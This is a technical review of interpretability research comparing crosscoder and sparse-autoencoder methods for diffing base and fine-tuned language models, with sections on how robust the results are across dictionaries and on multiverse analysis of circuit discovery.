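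BatchTopK should reduce both problems. It doesn't penalize length, so nothing pushes a useful base direction to zero. It also limits the number of active latents, which favours the three-latent dictionary as long as there is room for the extra latent.

### Latent scaling

To test whether a chat-only latent really is specific to the chat model, Minder and colleagues measure how much its chat direction helps to explain the base model's activations. They call this latent scaling. For a latent with chat direction d and activation zᵢ on token i, they look for the multiplier β that brings the latent as close as possible to a set of target vectors yᵢ:

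minimize Σ ‖βzᵢd − yᵢ‖²

Expanding the square gives

β²‖d‖² Σ zᵢ² − 2β Σ zᵢ(d · yᵢ) + Σ ‖yᵢ‖²

Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives

β = Σ zᵢ(d · yᵢ) / (‖d‖² Σ zᵢ²)

They calculate β once with the base model's activations as the targets and once with the chat model's. The ratio β(base) / β(chat) should be close to 0 for a latent specific to the chat model and close to 1 for one equally present in both. They use a ratio because directions overlap, so even a chat-specific latent may explain a little of the base activations by accident.

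In the decoupling example, the chat latent fires on 80 tokens, and the base model represents the feature on 60 of them. β(base) is therefore 60/80 = 0.75 and β(chat) is 1, so the ratio of β(base) to β(chat) is 0.75.

Changing the targets shows which fault is responsible. For the error ratio, the targets are what remains of the activations after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents. For the reconstruction ratio, they are the crosscoder's reconstructions. The examples give these values, ignoring shrinkage in the decoupling case:

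| Latent | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Complete shrinkage, λ = 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Latent decoupling | 0 | 0.75 |
| Feature present only in the chat model | 0 | 0 |

Minder and colleagues count a chat-only latent as truly chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

### 3,176 latents or 134

The two Gemma crosscoders each had 73,728 latents. Minder and colleagues trained them on activations from the middle layer, using 100 million tokens of web text and 100 million tokens of chat.

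| Type of latent | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |

Of the 3,176 chat-only latents in the L1 crosscoder, 2,132 had a ratio above 0.6, so they were largely present in the base model. At most 982 (31%) had both ratios below 0.6, as the stricter test for being chat-specific requires. Only one of the 134 BatchTopK latents had a ratio above 0.6.

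The L1 crosscoder also contained 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents with nearly the same direction, as decoupling would produce. However, about 60% of these pairs fired mainly in different contexts, so both models may represent those features in the same way but use them on different text.

BatchTopK found more chat-specific latents than L1 and fewer false ones, although how many more depends heavily on the threshold. With both ratios below 0.2, BatchTopK had 301 chat-specific latents and L1 had 13. With both below 0.8, they had 3,269 and 2,970. Δ misses many chat-specific latents even under BatchTopK, since only 134 reached its cutoff of 0.9, compared with the 301 that had both ratios below 0.2.

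The researchers repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models:

| Fine-tuned model | Fine-tuned-only latents, L1 | False (ratio above 0.6) | Fine-tuned-only latents, BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 96% | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98% | 0 | 0 |

The L1 results are consistently bad. The zeros for BatchTopK in the last two rows are less impressive than they look. On those pairs, the BatchTopK crosscoder had no fine-tuned-only latents at the usual cutoff, so there were none that could be false.

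### Closing the gap between the two models

Latent scaling measures what is in the activations, which may not matter for behaviour. Minder and colleagues therefore tested whether adding chat-specific latents could make the base model's activations work like the chat model's. For a set of latents S, they calculated

new activation = base activation + Σ over S of zⱼ dⱼ(chat)

They ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers and compared the next-token predictions with the model's normal ones using KL divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical.

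Adding all the latents closed 59% of the gap over whole responses and 78% over nine tokens near the start, with almost identical results for the two crosscoders. Because both captured about the same amount of the difference in behaviour, this measure of overall quality would not have shown that one of them gave a misleading list of chat-only latents.

The crosscoders differed when the researchers added only some of the latents. The researchers took the 3,176 chat-only latents from the L1 crosscoder and the 3,176 latents with the highest Δ from the BatchTopK crosscoder, then split each set in half by Δ. With BatchTopK, the higher-Δ half closed 50% of the gap on the early tokens, and the lower-Δ half closed 6%. With L1, the higher-Δ half did no better than the lower-Δ half, and sometimes did worse.

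Ranking the L1 crosscoder's latents by latent scaling instead worked nearly as well as using BatchTopK. So the L1 crosscoder did contain latents that mattered for chat behaviour, but the lengths of their directions didn't identify them. A researcher who already has an L1 crosscoder could use latent scaling to sort its latents instead of training a new crosscoder.

The latents that passed were also easier to interpret. Some latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder fired on requests for harmful instructions, on false statements by the user, or on questions about the model's feelings. About 40% of that crosscoder's chat-only latents fired mainly on the special tokens that mark where each turn of a conversation begins and ends. In the L1 crosscoder, the latents most affected by shrinkage and decoupling had clearly lower automated interpretability scores.

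### What matching L0 left uncontrolled

Minder and colleagues matched L0 to make the comparison fair, but the two crosscoders still differed in other ways. On held-out data, the L1 crosscoder explained about 84% of the variance in the base model and 85% in the chat model, compared with 88% and 87% for BatchTopK. The decoder directions started with a length of 0.05 in the L1 crosscoder and 1.0 in the BatchTopK one, and the researchers found this starting length crucial for convergence. The BatchTopK loss also included a term for reviving dead latents. The experiment therefore changed more than the sparsity method, although the two ratios detect the specific faults that the L1 penalty should cause.

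Two crosscoders with the same L0 can also represent different numbers of features. A decoupled pair uses two active latents for one feature, so an L1 crosscoder with many such pairs has fewer active latents left for other features. This may partly be why the L1 crosscoder explained less variance.

Matching L0 also determines how strong the L1 penalty has to be. Minder and colleagues raised the coefficient slightly halfway through training to bring L0 down from about 112. A higher target would have allowed a weaker penalty and probably less shrinkage. The three chat models fit this pattern:

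| Chat model | L1 coefficient | False chat-only latents |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.021 | 50% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.036 | 58% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.041 | 67% |

This is weak evidence, because the models differ in other ways and the same coefficient can have a different effect when activations are larger or smaller. Training several L1 crosscoders with different coefficients on the same pair of models would be a better test.

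### Why three groups looked like evidence

In the histogram that Lindsey and colleagues found, latents clustered at "base", "shared" and "chat", although they could have had any ratio of lengths. The clusters are less persuasive as evidence of three natural kinds because something in the training favoured separate groups.

But the loss function encourages such clusters. Because the penalty adds the two lengths, shortening a base direction by 0.01 reduces the penalty by the same amount however short the direction already is. The penalty could instead use the length of both directions joined into one vector, √(‖d(base)‖² + ‖d(chat)‖²). Then, with a chat length of 1 and a base length of 0.1, shortening the base direction by 0.01 would reduce the penalty by only about 0.001, so there would be little pressure to shorten it all the way to zero.

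Lindsey and colleagues knew about this choice and suggested the joined version for work that doesn't need to find model-specific latents. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a later Anthropic note by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reports that the joined version produces no model-specific latents.

The note also describes synthetic data in which some features really did belong to only one model, and the histogram again had three groups. Three clear groups would therefore appear if the usual reading were right, but shrinkage and decoupling would also produce them.

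Another clue was that Anthropic's crosscoders had nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents for the two models. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues couldn't reproduce this when they gave the two synthetic models different numbers of exclusive features, but they could when they drew all the features from a common pool and let some appear at different times in the two models. The crosscoder then represented those features as exclusive, in equal numbers for each model. This is very similar to decoupling, but it can't be the whole explanation for Gemma, where the L1 crosscoder had more than twice as many chat-only latents as base-only ones.

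### What BatchTopK can miss

BatchTopK has its own bias, which favors shared latents. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2, beats a chat-specific latent that reduces it by 1.0 only in the chat model. The researchers tried removing this bias by choosing the active latents separately for each model. They got more chat-only latents, but also more decoupling, and the number of latents that passed the test did not increase.

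The 134 is therefore not a count of the features that chat training introduced either. Some may be missing, and the crosscoder can't distinguish new features from ones that already existed in the base model but fired on different text. Minder and colleagues also studied only the middle layers of fairly small models, and said they didn't know how width and sparsity would affect the results.

Researchers have since adopted BatchTopK partly because of these findings. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026), for example, cites the risk that L1 will make shared features look specific to one model. Other researchers have changed the crosscoder further to correct its bias towards shared latents.

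In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) reserve some latents for each model and prevent those latents from reconstructing the other model's activations. On synthetic data with 2,048 features, 102 of them exclusive to one model, this design found more of the exclusive features than a standard BatchTopK crosscoder, but usually with more false positives. They consider this a good tradeoff for safety audits, where missing something is worse than checking a false alarm.

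They also compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The standard crosscoder found one broad latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. The new design found several more specific pro-China latents in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. But the researcher decides in advance how many latents to reserve for each model, here 5%, so the number of exclusive latents does not measure how much the models differ.

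In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) trained 48 crosscoders of both designs on a model that had learned to call software tools. Replacing the model's activations with the crosscoders' reconstructions raised the share of correct tool choices from 19% to an average of 50%. The size of the gain was almost unrelated to reconstruction error (a correlation of 0.08), so picking the crosscoder with the lowest error wouldn't have helped. An extra penalty on the reserved latents reduced the gain from 35 to 26 percentage points when 5% of the dictionary was reserved for each model. Shportko and colleagues think the penalty pushed information about tools back into the shared latents.

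### Comparing models without a crosscoder

A simpler approach is to subtract the base model's activations from the chat model's and train an ordinary SAE on the difference. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) tried this on the same Gemma pair. The SAE's reconstruction closed 88% of the gap in predictions between the two models, compared with 60% for the crosscoder's. The part of the difference that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct also closed 60%, so the crosscoder left out a lot that mattered for behaviour.

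An SAE trained on the chat model alone explained 91% of the variance in that model's activations, while the SAE trained on differences explained only 82% of the variance in those differences. But when the researchers used only the most chat-specific latents, the difference SAE closed much more of the gap. It had more such latents, but still did well with a dictionary of only 2,304. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* suggests that some of the difference between the two models' activations is noise that doesn't affect behaviour.

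Even a method that models only the differences between two models doesn't produce a list of new features. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) trained sparse latents to predict how reasoning training changed a model's MLP outputs. Every latent therefore describes part of the change, and there is no need to compare lengths. Yet a language-model judge classified about 48% of the latents as ordinary language features and 37% as features of technical subjects such as mathematics. Only about 9% seemed directly related to reasoning. Hu and colleagues note that a latent can show where the computation changed without showing whether the base model already had the underlying representation.

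Most of these comparisons lack a known answer. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) came closer to having one by using ten models that researchers had trained to have a particular quirk, such as believing a false fact or hiding a secret word. Its crosscoder has an extra loss term for reconstructing the difference between the two models. It found latents that controlled the trained behaviour in all ten, while existing crosscoders, including BatchTopK ones, found none with comparable effects. The new crosscoder's explained variance was usually within one or two percentage points of theirs.

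The new crosscoder only matched a method that examines differences in activations without training a dictionary. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a method that uses language models to describe how two models behave differently. An improved version of this method did about as well as an SAE-based one and usually found more abstract differences.

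## Repeating an analysis under other reasonable settings

A researcher with only the L1 crosscoder would have reported thousands of chat-only latents and would not have known that another sparsity method gives 134. One precaution is to repeat the analysis with other dictionaries and see whether the conclusion changes.

### A ranking that held up

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used Serbian to find out how much a text's surface form affects which latents fire. People write Serbian in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and a simple program can convert one into the other without changing a word. Karne ran 300 sentences through Gemma 3 27B in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, along with paraphrases. For each pair of texts, Karne compared the latents that fired on the last token:

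overlap = (latents active on both texts) / (latents active on either text)

| What differs between the two texts | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Script | 0.73 |
| Wording | 0.63 |
| Language | 0.50 |
| Script, language and wording | 0.39 |
| Script, language, wording and meaning | 0.13 |

These figures come from Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries with about 16,000 latents and an L0 between 10 and 20. The order stayed the same when Karne used dictionaries with a higher L0 or with 262,000 latents, although all the overlaps were lower in the wider dictionaries. The order also held for Llama 3.1 8B, where the overlap between scripts was only 0.48. Part of the order was almost guaranteed, since changing script, language and wording together should matter more than changing one of them. The order of the top three rows and the gap between 0.39 and 0.13 are more informative.

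A comparison like this has two advantages over a claim about a single latent. Each overlap is an average over hundreds of sentences and many latents, so losing one latent barely changes it. A new dictionary also affects both sides of the comparison, so if it lowered every overlap by 0.2, the order wouldn't change. To reverse the order of script and wording, it would have to lower the script overlap by at least 0.10 more than the wording overlap. A claim about one latent for diseases can fail because another seed doesn't produce that latent or because a wider dictionary has a separate latent for malaria.

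Comparisons are less reliable when a setting affects one side more than the other, as the L1 penalty did with the two models in the crosscoder.

Karne's other result, about labels, has weaker support across settings. Karne took latents that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose automated labels described content. At layer 53, these latents failed to fire on 7% of English paraphrases, 26% of Serbian versions in Latin script and 35% in Cyrillic. Karne repeated this test with two labelling models and three sizes of Gemma, but not with other widths or L0s. Latents in wider dictionaries tend to miss more examples, so the percentages could easily change. Some misses also reflect labels that were incomplete from the start. When Karne inspected 60 misses, only 58% of the sentences contained the labelled concept even partly.

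Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, studied a network that uses flashes of light in Antarctic ice to work out where neutrinos came from. They repeated their search for physical concepts with four seeds and checked their main result in dictionaries with different widths and values of k. Every dictionary had a latent that responded to bright events with little suspected noise, though its index changed from run to run. A latent for noisy events passed their tests with only one of the four seeds.

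The seed also affected the results when Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues switched latents off. Removing a whole family of latents that favoured clean events barely changed the predicted direction with three seeds, but changed it by about 10 degrees with the fourth. In that run, the family included a latent that the reconstruction depended on. They therefore draw conclusions about the network only from results that recur.

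### Adjusting for what a text is about

Zhong, Keith and Field (2026), in *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment*, used SAEs to estimate causal effects. Suppose someone wants to know whether reading the news on a phone makes people share more articles. An article's topic may affect both which device people use and whether they share the article, so a fair comparison has to adjust for topic. Zhong and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on numerical representations of texts and selected latents that helped to predict the device, stopping when the rest no longer improved the prediction. They then used these latents to compare similar texts.

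This procedure gives a simple check on width. If it selects nearly every latent, the dictionary is probably too small to separate the relevant topics. With 32 latents, it selected almost all of them in the tests with several topics. With 128, it typically selected a little over 40. Passing this check doesn't show that the dictionary is large enough, because a topic that no latent represents doesn't affect the count.

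Zhong and colleagues simulated the cause and the outcome, so they knew the true effect was 2 and could compare settings directly. Even so, no value of k was best, because smaller values generally gave more accurate estimates, while larger ones gave confidence intervals that contained the true effect more often.

The selected latents varied far more than the estimates. In ten simulations with three topics, the procedure selected between 22 and 109 of the 128 latents. Across all 100 simulations, the estimate's typical error was about 0.04, compared with 0.16 without adjustment. A researcher could therefore trust the estimate more than the list of selected latents.

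The statistical method mattered too. Using the same SAE on European laws with several topics each, Zhong and colleagues got an average error of 0.03 by matching similar texts and 0.13 by using double machine learning. But matching without the selection step kept only 0.25% of the texts in the treated group, so the lower error is based on very little of the data.

### Measuring two dictionaries at different tokens

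Researchers often test whether a latent matters by switching it off and measuring how much the model's next-token predictions change. They usually do this at the token where the latent fires most strongly, which depends on the dictionary. Suppose the same latent exists in two dictionaries, and switching it off has an effect of 0.02 at one token and 0.20 at another. If it fires most strongly at a different one of these tokens in each dictionary, it will look ten times as important in one dictionary as in the other.

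In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Noël (2026) tested how often this happens by training six SAEs from the same starting weights on each of two Gemma models, changing one choice at a time, such as the learning rate, k or the order of the data. Any two SAEs for the same model had the same strongest token for only 14% of latents in Gemma 2 2B and 11% in Gemma 3 1B. The overlap was higher between Google's published dictionaries, at 30–48% of matched latents.

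Noël then measured each latent's effect at a token where the latent fired in all six SAEs. The table shows how much of the variation in measured effects came from latents having different effects in different SAEs.

| Language model | Each SAE's own strongest tokens | Shared tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 11.9% | 2.4% |

Another reasonable way of choosing the shared tokens gave 0.0% and 6.3%, so the improvement for Gemma 3 depends partly on that choice. Noël had earlier concluded that a latent's importance isn't a property of the latent, but withdrew the claim after this experiment.

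The result covers only latents that fired on a common token in all six SAEs, which were 55% of those tested in one model and 35% in the other. The SAEs also shared their starting weights, so latents with the same index meant much the same thing in each. SAEs with different seeds may share only about 30% of their latents.

Changing how effects were measured also reversed a result. Noël compared the rarest latents in a trained dictionary with similarly rare ones in a random dictionary. Switching off the trained latents had 0.68 times as much effect as switching off the random ones, but 1.69 times as much when each effect was divided by the size of the change to the activations. Both differences were statistically significant, so a researcher who tried only one version could have reported either conclusion with confidence.

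### Running every combination

Changing one setting at a time can miss combinations that matter. In a multiverse analysis, which Steegen and colleagues proposed for psychology in 2016, researchers list the reasonable options for every choice and run the analysis with every combination, called a specification. Four choices with three options each give 81 specifications.

A specification curve plots all the results from lowest to highest, above a grid that shows which options produced each one. If all the negative results used the same option, their marks line up in that option's row, and a reader can see that the sign depends on it.

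The main objection is that the specifications may not all answer the same question. Okubo (2026), in *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls*, gives the example of whether union members earn more. The result looked fragile across all the specifications, with one in five estimates negative. But whether to adjust for occupation depends on whether occupation influences union membership or the other way round. When Okubo grouped the specifications by causal assumptions like these, union members earned significantly more under each of the six sets of assumptions that allowed an estimate.

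All specifications in a *multiverse analysis* must therefore estimate the same quantity, or at least comparable ones (*Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis*, 2026). The paper also doesn't treat the specifications as a random sample, so agreement among 80% of them doesn't mean that a conclusion has an 80% chance of being true.

The same problem can arise with dictionaries. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues found a latent at layer 2 of their network that corresponds to depth in the detector, but found none at the final layer. Both results can be correct because they describe different layers, so it would be a mistake to count them as conflicting evidence.

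### A multiverse of circuits

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) is the fullest example in interpretability. It studies circuit discovery, or finding the connections inside a model that produce a particular behaviour. It doesn't use SAEs or dictionaries, so its percentages don't estimate how often dictionaries disagree.

Mahale used the task on which Makelov and colleagues tested SAEs, where GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. The options all came from published code:

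| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Objective used to find the circuit | 6 |
| How to disable a connection, and what to replace it with | 22 |
| Wording of the prompts | 2 |
| Seed for choosing the prompts | 5 |
| Metric for evaluating the circuit | 4 |
| Threshold that determines its size | 3 |

Multiplying these gives 15,840 specifications. A seventh objective crashed every time. Only 7,561 of the 15,840 produced a circuit. A program turned each circuit into a claim about whether the behaviour happens mainly in early, middle or late layers, and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed.

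If N specifications produce claims, and n of them make a particular claim, the share of pairs that disagree is

disagreement = 1 − (sum of n(n − 1) over all claims) / (N(N − 1))

| Comparison | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|
| All specifications | 73.2% |
| Same evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Same circuit size, with size removed from the claim | 27.1% |

The most common conclusion, reached under 41% of the specifications, was that a distributed circuit in the early layers carries the behaviour. The next most common, reached under 28%, was that a sparse circuit in the late layers does. Two researchers using published methods could therefore give contradictory accounts of the same behaviour.

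The 73.2% partly reflects specifications that answer different questions. The sufficiency metric measures whether a circuit can produce the behaviour alone, while comprehensiveness measures whether the behaviour disappears without it. The 59.4% is fairer for that reason, but about 77% of the pairs behind it come from comprehensiveness alone. This is because specifications that used comprehensiveness almost always produced a circuit, whereas 78% of those that used sufficiency produced none.

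The 27.1% also combines small and large circuits, whose results differed greatly. All circuits with 5,000 connections or more led to the same claim, probably because a circuit that large touches most of the model. In a version of the calculation that kept size in the claim, about 45% of same-size pairs with 2,000 connections or fewer led to different claims.

Mahale also had to choose how to turn circuits into claims. Moving the boundaries between sparse, moderate and distributed made little difference, with disagreement staying between 70% and 77%. Removing size from the claim, while still letting circuit size vary, lowered disagreement to 57%. All these claims are about location and size, and a claim about how the model picks out the right name might be more or less stable.

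The circuits do contain information. Among circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs disagreed when size remained in the claim, compared with 42% for random circuits. These are averages, and the difference doesn't hold at every size. Random circuits with 1,000 connections or more always gave the same claim because they touched every part of the model, so even perfect agreement can be uninformative.

Mahale found little evidence that the different circuits were different descriptions of the same mechanism. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of its connections, and two circuits got the same examples right barely more often than chance. But the study covers only one small model and one task. Mahale had planned to repeat it on Pythia-160M but had not yet done so.

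### The same design for dictionaries

A dictionary study could begin with a narrow question about one layer, such as whether a single latent distinguishes "river bank" from "investment bank". The researcher would write down in advance what counts as a yes, such as one latent that sorts 90% of new sentences correctly. This question would be a good trial before moving to questions that are harder to check, because a classifier trained directly on the activations can show whether they contain the distinction.

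| Choice | Options | Needs new training? |
|---|---|---|
| Type of SAE | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | Yes |
| Width | 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 | Yes |
| L0 | 50, 100, 200 | Yes |
| Seed | Three | Yes |
| Checkpoint | Halfway, final | No |
| Accuracy needed for a yes | 90%, 95% | No |

This requires training 81 SAEs and gives 324 specifications. The researcher should count a dictionary with no suitable latent as a no, because discarding it would leave an unbalanced set like Mahale's. The researcher should also decide which dictionaries to exclude, such as those with many dead latents, before seeing the results.

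Suppose that, at the final checkpoint and the 90% standard, 60 dictionaries give a yes and 21 give a no. The share of pairs that disagree is

1 − (60 × 59 + 21 × 20) / (81 × 80) = 39%

That number is useful mainly when broken down by width, L0 and seed. If all 21 negative answers come from the 27 narrowest dictionaries, the researcher can report that the distinction appears reliably at the two larger widths. If the negative answers are spread evenly over widths and L0s but differ between seeds, no choice of width or L0 will settle the question. Three seeds may not be enough for every layer, because Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents were generally more common in the earlier layers of GPT-2 and Gemma 2.

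AI agents could help find options the researcher hasn't considered. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), the conclusions of agents that analysed the same data varied about as much as those of human teams, and the agents cost far less. A prompt that strongly encouraged a particular conclusion could also push the agents towards it, so the researcher would need to publish the prompts.

Training a grid of 81 SAEs is realistic, since Wang and colleagues trained 90 for their study of steering. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours per SAE on one GPU. At that rate, the grid would take 972 GPU-hours, or about five days on eight GPUs. Noël's much smaller training runs took about 40 minutes each, which would cut the total to 54 hours but leave the SAEs badly undertrained. For Gemma 3, a researcher could start without training any, using the SAEs that Google published for selected layers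 in twelve combinations of width and L0.

Researchers could first try the repeated analysis on synthetic data, which would take little compute. Training an SAE with 4,096 latents on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark takes 15 to 20 minutes on one high-end GPU, so training 81 SAEs of that size would take 20 to 27 hours. Because the true features are known, the trial would also show how often the answer that most dictionaries give is wrong.
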